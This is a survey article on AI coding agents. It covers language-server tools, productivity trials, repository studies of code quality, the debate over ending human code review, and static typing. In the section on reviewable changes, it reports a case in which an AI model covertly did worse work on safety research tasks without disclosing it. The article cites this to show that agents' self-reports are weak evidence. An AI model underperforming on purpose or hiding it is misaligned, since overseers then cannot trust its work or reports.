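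Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Code Isn't Memory*. They work for the company that makes SuperCoder, a coding agent with an index that combines a call graph with search by keyword and by meaning. With Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, switching the index on raised the share of tasks solved from 41.9 to 50.4 percent. The share of tasks in which the agent reached at least one correct file within its first five rose from 44.3 to 84.5 percent. But OpenCode, an agent that relies on text search, scored 75.3 percent on the second measure and solved 45.3 percent of the tasks. Neither result was statistically different from SuperCoder's with the index on. Much of the 40-point gain in finding files therefore came from how badly SuperCoder searched without its index. Xu's result for Haiku fits this, since structure helped most where the agent was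 bad at searching text. Lin and colleagues advise the opposite, that structure mainly helps agents that already search well, but they tested only one agent.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent an actual language server, so the agent could go to a definition, list references, show a file's outline, search for a symbol across the project, and trace which functions call which. Adding these tools raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 68.4 to 70.4 percent with the model MiniMax-M2.1 and from 66.2 to 67.6 percent with GLM-4.7, and the agent took slightly fewer steps. Gains of this size could be mostly chance, since *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) found that an unchanged agent's scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points across repeated runs.

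Song and colleagues then trained their own model on examples of good language server use. It solved about as many tasks as before (61.0 against 61.4 percent) while reading 23.7 percent fewer tokens and taking 17.5 percent fewer steps. They warn that some of the saving came from the extra training rather than the tools. Even so, agents may need training to use these tools well, since untrained agents rarely use them.

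### Which IDE features agents replaced, and which they call

Agents have most clearly replaced the IDE features for finding the right place in the code. For a strong model with a bug report that names the function, text search works as well as a language server and costs less. An agent that writes whole edits also doesn't need the completion pop-up, although the information behind it is still useful. In an example from Kiro's documentation, a developer wants to know what an `s3Client` object can do. The agent queries the language server and gets the same list an editor would have shown, so it doesn't have to guess names.

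Vendors now ship language servers as optional tools for agents. Claude Code gained one in December 2025, according to the release note *github anthropics/claude-code v2.0.74*. Anthropic's tools reference says that Claude Code still searches with `find` and `grep` by default on macOS and Linux, and that the language server tool stays inactive until the user installs a plugin. The tool isn't available in cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* lists plugins for 11 languages and describes their navigation as more precise than grep, but warns that some servers use a lot of memory on large projects. It advises users with this problem to disable the plugin and go back to text search. Kiro has a built-in parser for 18 languages that finds functions and classes by name, but it needs a language server to find references or rename a symbol. Docker's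 *LSP Tool* also connects agents built with Docker's software to language servers.

With the plugins, the language server also reports type errors and missing imports to Claude Code after each edit, so Claude Code can correct them before it moves on. This feedback may prove more useful than navigation, but none of the experiments above measured it separately.

When debugging, agents mostly ignore the IDE's debugger. They add print statements, run the program and read the output instead, and some evidence now suggests that they lose little by doing so. Magnuson and colleagues gave one agent a shell (a command line) and another an interactive Python debugger instead, and ran both three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent solved 56.7 percent of tasks and the debugger agent 49.6 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B, they solved 56.7 and 40.3 percent.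 The debugger agent solved some tasks that the shell agent missed, but a second run of the shell agent solved even more of those missed tasks. Giving an agent both tools didn't improve results either.

This doesn't settle whether debuggers help agents with hard bugs. Only 22 of the 500 tasks needed changes to three or more files, and few involved faults that build up over a long run of the program, where stepping through it helps most. Both models may also have had far more training with shells than with debuggers. Magnuson and colleagues cite two studies consistent with this. In one, a debugger helped when a separate agent specialised in using it, and in the other, training improved agents' use of one.

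The evidence is thinnest for refactoring. Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, found that model-written refactorings in ten open-source Java projects often changed what the program did and failed its tests. Static checks and repeated repair guided by the test results made the refactorings more reliable. Plain text editing can also be wasteful. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), replacing an agent's structure-aware editing tool with plain string replacement lowered the share of tasks it solved with GPT-5-mini by 1.4 points and raised its cost by 39 percent.

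Some tools leave the change itself to the IDE. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes agents that watch a developer rename one item, say from "Join" to "Query", and work out which other names should change to match. If the developer accepts a suggestion, the IDE's own rename command carries it out. Kiro's agent can also call the language server's rename command. It asks for approval for each file and refuses the edit if a file has changed in the meantime. None of these studies compared an agent that calls such a command with one that edits the text by hand. Xu's renaming test came closest, but its agent received only a list of references and had to make every change itself.

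## Trials and repository studies of speed and code quality

An agent that does well on benchmark tasks doesn't necessarily speed up a whole project, and its code may create extra work for maintainers later. Researchers have looked for both effects in repository studies and randomised trials. Repository studies compare the histories of projects that adopted AI tools with those of similar projects that didn't. In randomised trials, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks.

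### Projects before and after they adopted agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) followed 518 open-source GitHub projects, most of which received their first pull request from an agent in the spring or summer of 2025. In 401 "agent-first" projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace. The other 117, the "IDE-first" projects, already contained configuration files for Cursor, Windsurf or Copilot.

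A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because teams may bring in an agent just when a project is getting busy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore matched the adopters with projects in the same programming language that had a similar record of activity but no agent. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the matched projects from the change in the adopters. If an adopter goes from 100 commits a month to 150 while its matches go from 100 to 110, the estimated effect of the agent is 50 minus 10, or 40 commits a month.

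The design is "staggered" because projects adopted agents in different months. A project that adopted in July can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in May, but only until July. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model using only the months in which a project had no agent. It predicts a project's output from the project's usual level, the general level across all projects that month, and features such as size, age and number of contributors. The effect is the average gap between the adopters' actual output and what the model predicts for them without an agent. The model works in logarithms, so the coefficient of 0.309 for commits means a rise of e^0.309 − 1, or 36 percent.

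They measured quality with SonarQube, a static analysis program that counts warnings about possible faults and computes cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The table compares their results with those of an earlier study by the same group. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study, compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 that had not. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

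| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent, agent-first projects | Agent, IDE-first projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Agarwal and colleagues report in summary that warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent, which are roughly the midpoints of the results for the two groups. The rise in warnings is much less certain in the IDE-first group because it has so few projects and only 73 matches. The 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to +49 percent, so warnings may not have risen in that group at all.

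The difference in speed between the groups is clearer. The interval for the change in commits in IDE-first projects is about −14 to +23 percent, which excludes the agent-first group's 36 percent increase. Agent-first projects made about twice as many commits as predicted in the month of adoption and were still adding far more code than predicted six months later. IDE-first projects got a small boost for about three months and then fell below the prediction. The earlier AI tool may not explain this difference, because the IDE-first projects were also more popular and had about six times as many pull requests at the median. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such mature projects can't merge an agent's changes as freely.

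A difference-in-differences estimate is valid only if the adopters and their matches would have followed parallel paths without the agent. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the paths were parallel before adoption. In the IDE-first group, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, which the agent can't have caused. Agarwal and colleagues describe such signs as isolated but "concerning". The AI IDE may already have been making the code more complex, in which case it accounts for part of the 43 percent.

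Some teams classed as agent-first had probably used AI before, since autocomplete leaves few traces. Projects also needed at least ten agent pull requests to count as adopters, which leaves out those that tried an agent and soon gave up. Excluding them may make the speed gains look larger than they would be for a typical adopter.

### What the Cursor study adds

He and colleagues found that projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month. This gain disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity remained. Most of the extra warnings came from the added code. When they adjusted for each project's size and pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9 percent.

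Hao He and colleagues also found that projects added less code after their complexity or warnings rose. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's speed boost, and it rose far less than that. They suspect that many developers were enthusiastic at first, then became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects were still faster in months when developers edited Cursor's configuration files.

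Complexity rose by similar amounts whether projects adopted an AI editor or an agent. The increase therefore seems to come with AI-written code in general, and staying in an IDE doesn't prevent it.

Instructions to the agent might help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the same agent-first projects by whether they had committed instruction or configuration files for AI tools. Complexity rose by 53 percent in projects without such files and 27 percent in projects with them, and warnings rose by 24 and 14 percent, respectively. Given the standard errors, these differences between the groups could be due to chance. Teams that write such files may also be more careful in general or use better models, and some may have added the files only after the agent arrived. The files are still worth trying because they take little effort to write.

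### METR's trials

By contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. The study came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

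With AI, people may write longer code or split their work more finely, which raises counts of lines and pull requests even if they get no more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomization and measuring how long each took. Most earlier trials had found that people worked faster with AI, but on set exercises. In one at ANZ Bank, described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), people using an assistant finished Python exercises 42 percent faster.

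The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for later models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters because many other estimates rely on self-reports.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

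By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because the coin flip might require them to do the work without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial thus lost many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report their hours, since they did other work while waiting.

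METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a higher estimate. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay. It is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but might lead even more of them to refuse to join.

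Despite these problems, trials can rule out the possibility that one group did better because its developers were keener or more skilled, which repository studies can't do, as long as participants accept their random assignment. Trials can also measure working time, which GitHub doesn't record. But a two-hour task ends long before complexity builds up. Repository studies cover months of ordinary work in hundreds of projects, but they can't show for certain why a team adopted the tool.

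### Records from 2026

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, both terminal agents, in early January 2026. They used data from colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents. Through April, the engineers merged 24 percent more than predicted (interval about 14 to 34 percent), and the increase showed no clear sign of fading.

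These engineers had used Copilot in their IDEs for years, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents add little once a team has an AI IDE. The Microsoft data are newer than Agarwal's and track people instead of projects. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and better agents are probably part of the reason.

Engineers who had used Copilot in an IDE were more likely to try Copilot CLI, but had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this is because they had a familiar tool to return to. This is a small piece of direct evidence that some engineers stay with the IDE even when a terminal agent is available.

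The study didn't measure code quality, and the engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The finding that Copilot CLI users gained more than Claude Code users (25 percent versus 11 percent) calls for particular caution, since engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI coding tools increased commits much more than releases. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers from a year earlier. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent once they added agents that work alone. With all three, releases rose by only 30 percent. More new apps appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps didn't increase. Demirer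 and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

Company evidence from the second half of 2026 is weaker. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports on six rounds of surveys sent to 500 Claude Code users over five months. In 73 percent of responses, users reported better code quality, though some complained of overly complex or buggy code. The surveys received only 405 of a possible 3,000 responses, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

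### Defects and understanding

Complexity and warnings are only indirect signs of bugs, and the evidence on actual bugs is more favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined files in which a person later fixed a bug, and checked who had made the last change before the fix. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But the last change isn't always the one that caused the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after the project adopted Claude Code, which could mean more bugs or more effort spent on old ones.

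Averages may also hide large differences between tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that they differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), a newer randomised trial, tested whether developers understand what an agent has written for them. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their files and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by the time the study appeared in July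 2026. A newer model would probably write a better game, but that alone wouldn't help students understand it.

### How far the results apply

Trials and repository studies go out of date quickly. Within about a year, METR's estimate went from 19 percent slower for its original group to 18 percent faster for the members who returned. Repository studies need months of data after adoption, so they usually describe tools that developers have since replaced. Agarwal's data end in November 2025, and newer models may write simpler code. Readers can allow for this only if they know when an experiment took place, but *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a review of studies of coding agents, found only five that gave the date.

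None of these samples consists of safety-critical software. Nearly half of the projects in the Cursor study were written mainly in TypeScript, which is used mostly for web applications. C, the usual language of embedded controllers, was not among the top five languages. The speed gains probably carry over poorly to safety-critical software. If they shrink at every step that needs people, they should shrink further for a brake controller, which must pass many more checks than a web application before release.

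The quality results can't show whether agent-written code is safe enough for safety-critical software. Many of the faults SonarQube warns about are harmless, and a line that triggers no warning could make an infusion pump give a fatal dose. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand hours of use would not show up in a two-hour trial task or, most likely, in a few months of commits. The rise in complexity is more relevant, because people must check every path through a safety-critical program, and code that is harder to follow takes more work to check. Checking could therefore use up some of the time an agent saves in writing the code.

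## Whether people still need to review code: the argument and the evidence

Much of the checking that agents leave to people is code review, and some researchers now argue that teams should stop requiring it. Whether that is wise depends partly on how much human reviewers catch, which researchers have studied for fifty years.

### What human reviewers find

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes IBM's formal inspections. Four people study the code separately and then meet. One of them talks the others through every branch of the logic, and a moderator, usually from another project, notes each error without letting the group start fixing it. In a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 82 percent of all the errors known after six months of use. About half were logic errors, mostly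 cases the programmers had left out. The 82 percent figure comes from a single program by two programmers, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed.

Inspections take a lot of time. For operating system code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting itself. He advises at most two two-hour sessions a day, because people find fewer errors after two hours. The Aetna team went through its code at 539 statements an hour, so the right speed depends on the kind of program.

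Most teams now use a lighter form of review, in which colleagues read a change on screen and comment when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but few comments concerned defects, and those were mostly about small logic errors. Reviewers mainly needed to understand the change, and teams benefited by sharing knowledge of the code. These findings don't contradict Fagan, because a count of comments doesn't show what share of the bugs reviewers caught. Still, a quick read by one colleague probably finds much less than an inspection by four.

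Reviewers also find fewer defects per line in large changes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, which ended in 2006. The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply when changes exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of at most 60 to 90 minutes. It comes from the company that made Cisco's review tool, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line. Its advice on session length agrees with Fagan's.

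### Reading speed against agents' output

Suppose a developer runs three agents, and each opens five pull requests of 200 lines a day. That makes 3,000 lines, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. If people review for at most four hours a day, as Fagan advises, the team needs the following staff:

| Kind of review | Lines per hour | Lines per day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, near Cisco's upper limit | 400 | 1,600 | 2 |
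| One reader, Fagan's rate for operating system code | 150 | 600 | 5 |
| Inspection by teams of four | 150 | 600 per team | 20 |

The twenty inspectors would also each need almost five hours a day to prepare. If the developer instead wrote 150 lines a day by hand, one colleague could read them in an hour. Reviewers would also have less to do if they read only part of the AI tool's output. If 300 of the 3,000 lines affect safety, one person can read those in two hours, even at the slower rate.

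### Whether AI reviewers can do the job

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop trying to keep up and let an independent agent review every change, stepping in only when agents are uncertain or the risk is high. He would keep human approval for new architecture and for regulated code, such as flight control software, where a named person must answer for the result. This is a position paper without new data, and its argument rests on three premises.

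Monperrus's first claim is that agents can serve every purpose of review at least as well as people, and more cheaply. He cites the steep rise in SWE-bench scores and studies from 2022 and 2023 in which AI review comments often matched those of trained reviewers. An agent can also read the whole project and run its tests, while a human reviewer often sees only the changed lines. But SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported bugs, which is a different task from noticing unreported ones.

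The most serious objection is that a model may miss mistakes in code written by a similar model, because the two may share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and recommends panels of different models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) could not assess the size of the risk from project records, because they identify neither the models nor the true defects. The study proposes planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one.

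*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all the textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, but comments in the code described the correct behaviour, so it only had to compare the code with the comments. When the bugs broke the conventions of a particular field and the comments gave no hint, Claude's detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the function. A panel of four models from three families had the same range. Using different models therefore didn't remove the problem, although five functions are too few to show how common it is.

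*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on real mistakes, using 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for Django. All 90 passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could also write and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches each model accepted.

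| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models wrongly rejected about 9 percent of the correct patches. A reviewer like this is still useful. According to Shen and colleagues, about 17 in every 100 Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter ones. Opus at high effort would accept about 8 of those 17 and most of the 83 correct patches, cutting the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 17 to roughly 9 percent. An Opus review cost about nine cents on average.

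The labels in this experiment are debatable. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the data no longer show that high effort is better than low. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose agent software puts each change through an AI review, though the results do little to promote it.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found nearly the reverse pattern on benchmark programs with planted bugs. AI reviewers accepted only about 1 percent of the buggy programs but rejected 14 to 16 percent of the correct ones, depending on the prompt. The kind of bug may explain the difference, since the agents' wrong patches had already passed one set of tests. AI reviewers may therefore do best on bugs that a working agent would have caught anyway.

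None of these experiments gave people and AI the same defects to find, so they don't show which is the better reviewer. Using both can also narrow what people check. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code with and without a review written by ChatGPT. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), those who started from the AI review looked mainly at the places it flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. A team could avoid this by having the person read the code before seeing the AI's comments.

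Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Monperrus argues that agents can do this better, by writing explanations and updating the documentation at every merge. But explanations help only if people read and absorb them, and in the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students understood their own programs less well when an agent had written them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that over 95 percent of AI comments concerned improvements or defects, while people also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6 percent of the AI's suggestions, a significantly lower share than of people's suggestions. People's understanding of the code matters most when something goes wrong, because if an infusion pump fails on a ward, somebody has to know the code well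 enough to find out why.

### Whether human review still gives assurance

The second premise is that human review of agents' code is a dead end. Agents produce long, plausible changes with errors that are hard to see, so Monperrus expects reviewers to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. As the queue of changes grows, reviewers will have even less time for each one.

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to pick out those about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI annotators labelled passages in the sample. One was told to look for ways AI might erode review, another for ways it might strengthen review, and the third was neutral. The researchers used these labels to build, largely by hand, a causal model of 26 factors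 and 67 relationships.

In the model, agents increase the amount of code waiting for review. Reviewers respond by reading less closely, and the workload also reduces their motivation, so they miss more. They are less careful when code looks polished and more careful when they distrust AI. They also have to work out the purpose of agent-written code themselves, because often nobody can explain it. Shallow reviews then leave the team with less understanding of its code and less practice at reviewing, which makes later reviews worse.

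The outcome also depends on how the team manages review. According to Agarwal and colleagues, holding developers responsible for their agents' code makes reviews more thorough, and requiring human approval only for important changes keeps the queue short. Their sources disagreed about whether full automation helps or harms code quality. Their model is a summary of opinions, some from vendors and some possibly AI-written, and they present it as a theory for others to test. It does suggest that if reviewers miss errors because they have too much to read, a team can reduce the amount they review instead of ending human review.

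GitHub records don't settle whether human review is weakening. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14 percent, the usual level for human-written ones. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, while the author was the only reviewer of 21.5 percent of human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

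The less favourable reading seems closer to the truth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people involved in agent pull requests often steer the agent without independently checking the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The drop suggests but doesn't prove that people are paying less attention, since cleaner code could also lead to fewer comments.

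Even if human reviewers miss many errors, a second agent may not catch them, because the request itself can be wrong. Suppose a request asks for a button that silences all of a pump's alarms for two minutes. One agent writes the code, another confirms that it matches the request, and neither points out that the alarm for a blocked tube must keep sounding. An experienced engineer or a nurse might point that out. Monperrus would have people handle any change that depends on requirements the agents haven't seen, but a team can't identify those changes if nobody has noticed that a requirement is missing.

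### Cost and accountability

The third premise is economic. Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and that authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that as AI reviewers improve, people catch too few extra defects to justify the time and delay. He doesn't estimate how many they still catch, so his claim that human review is already no longer worthwhile is a guess. The guess is reasonable when the defect is a typo in a help page, but in a brake controller a single missed defect could outweigh years of saved hours.

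The main objection to treating review purely as overhead is accountability. Someone has to answer for a change that causes harm, and an AI reviewer can't. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source policies that generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Aviation certification requires independent review of the most critical software. An engineer who approves a change without reading it can take the blame, but the approval doesn't make the code any safer. Teams that need accountability therefore have to give reviewers enough time to read the code.

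### What merge rates show

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects until November 2025. The last column of the table adjusts for differences between projects, some of which merge nearly every pull request.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
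| Claude Code | 219 | 76% | 84% |
| Codex | 6,057 | 90% | 74% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% | 64% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69% | 60% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% | 43% |

Before adjustment, the projects merged about 85 percent of people's pull requests. The adjustment moves Codex from first place to second, probably because many of its pull requests went to projects that merge readily. Merge rates also varied by task. They were often above 80 percent for changes to documentation, dependencies and build settings, mostly between 60 and 80 percent for new functions and user interfaces, and lower for work on connecting language models to a program.

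A merge shows that somebody accepted the change, but that person may be the developer who started the agent, or the task may be so simple that nobody looked closely. One Codex pull request in the study was merged within about a day, after 14 automated checks, with no recorded discussion by human reviewers. Projects also reject correct code, for instance because they no longer want the feature.

Bugs that appear after merging are a better measure of quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many merged human-written ones and found that slightly fewer of the agent pull requests had introduced a bug, though the difference was negligible and mostly not statistically significant. They identified bugs by searching later commits for words such as "fix" and tracing the repaired lines back to their origin, which misses bugs that haven't been fixed yet.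 The comparison also covers only changes that had passed each project's existing checks, often including human review. The result is encouraging for agents working under those checks, but it can't show what would happen without them.

### What makes a change reviewable

If people are to keep reading agents' code, teams need a way to reject changes that nobody can review properly. A change is reviewable if it meets four conditions, all of which a program can largely check:

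- **Size.** The change has at most 200 lines, or 400 if the code is simple. At 150 lines an hour, 200 lines take 80 minutes, about as long as a reviewer can concentrate.
- **Traceability.** Every changed function has a link to a numbered requirement and to a test of that requirement. A program can find missing links, but a person must judge whether the requirement is right.
- **Readable structure.** No function exceeds a complexity limit set by the team, and the change adds no static analysis warnings. Complexity tends to rise after projects adopt agents, so teams can't assume that new code will meet this condition.
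- **Known origin.** The version control record names the model and its version, the instructions it received, and the person who answers for the change.

The harness should create the record of origin automatically, because an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

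A 1,200-line pull request titled "improve alarm handling" would fail on size, and probably on traceability, before anyone opened it. The team could have the agent split it into six changes, each with its own requirement. Reading all six would still take eight hours at 150 lines an hour, but the reviewer could spread the work over several days and reject one change without delaying the others.

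## What static typing catches and what it costs in development speed

A type checker catches mistakes about what kind of value a piece of code handles, which leaves reviewers with less to look for. Unlike a reviewer's attention, its accuracy doesn't decline after two hours. Programmers have long disagreed about whether this is worth the time spent writing extra declarations and getting code to pass the checker. AI agents now do much of that extra work, which changes the tradeoff.

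### Kinds of typing

Static languages check types before the program runs, while dynamic ones check each operation as it happens, and languages also differ in how strict they are. If a Python program adds a number to a piece of text, it stops with an error when it reaches that line. If that line is in a pump's routine for handling a blocked tube, a nurse may be the first person to see the error.

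Strong and weak typing have no agreed definitions, but programmers usually call a language weak if it quietly converts or reinterprets values whose types don't match. C is weak in this sense even though it is static. Python is dynamic but strong, so `"5" + 3` is an error. JavaScript, which is dynamic and weak, turns the 3 into text and produces "53".

Gradual typing lets programmers add types to some parts of a program and leave the rest unchecked. TypeScript adds such types to JavaScript. Its compiler checks the types and then removes them, so they don't catch a value of the wrong type that arrives while the program is running. Python has optional type annotations but doesn't enforce them, so a team has to run a separate checker such as mypy.

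| Language | Typing | Rejects before running | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Dynamic, strong, optionally gradual | Text that isn't valid Python | All type errors, unless the team uses a checker |
| TypeScript | Gradual | Misspelled properties, arguments of the wrong type | Anything marked `any`, wrong data from outside |
| C | Static, weak | A record where the code needs a number | Mixed number types, reads past the end of an array |
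| Ada | Static, strong | Sums of two separately declared number types | Out-of-range results, which a check stops at run time |
| Rust | Static, strong | Mixed number types, use of memory after its release | Bad array positions, which a check stops at run time; some errors in code marked `unsafe` |

### A unit error that types can stop, and one they can't

Thruster firings change a spacecraft's momentum, which engineers measure in newton-seconds or pound-force-seconds. In Ada, a programmer can give each unit its own type:

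```ada
type Newton_Seconds is new Float;
type Pound_Force_Seconds is new Float;

Total  : Newton_Seconds := 0.0;
Firing : Pound_Force_Seconds := 10.0;

Total := Total + Firing;   -- the compiler rejects this line
```

Both types hold ordinary decimal numbers, but Ada won't add one to the other. The programmer has to convert the value explicitly and should also multiply it by about 4.45. The compiler can't check that factor, so if the programmer converts the type but forgets to multiply, the program still compiles and the total is wrong.

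Similar declarations in C would not create distinct types, because C's `typedef` only gives an existing type a second name. Rust can make the same distinction as Ada by wrapping each kind of number in its own type.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units for the same data. According to the mishap investigation board's report (1999), ground software wrote the effect of thruster firings to a data file in pound-force-seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, as the file's specification required, and so underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above Mars instead of the planned 226.

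Giving each unit its own type in both programs would not by itself have prevented this mistake. The file held bare numbers, so the first program would have dropped the type when writing them, and the second would have typed them as newton-seconds when reading them. Both programs would still have compiled. Types could have helped if the routine that wrote the file had accepted only newton-seconds, but its programmer would have needed to know that the file required them. Recording the unit in the file or testing the two programs together could also have exposed the mistake.

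### Experiments with programmers

To measure the effect of typing, the computer scientist Stefan Hanenberg designed a small language with a static and a dynamic version that differed in little else. In his study, *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2010), 49 students spent about 27 hours writing a scanner, which splits a program's text into words and symbols, and a parser. Those using the dynamic version finished a basic scanner sooner, and the quality of the parsers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

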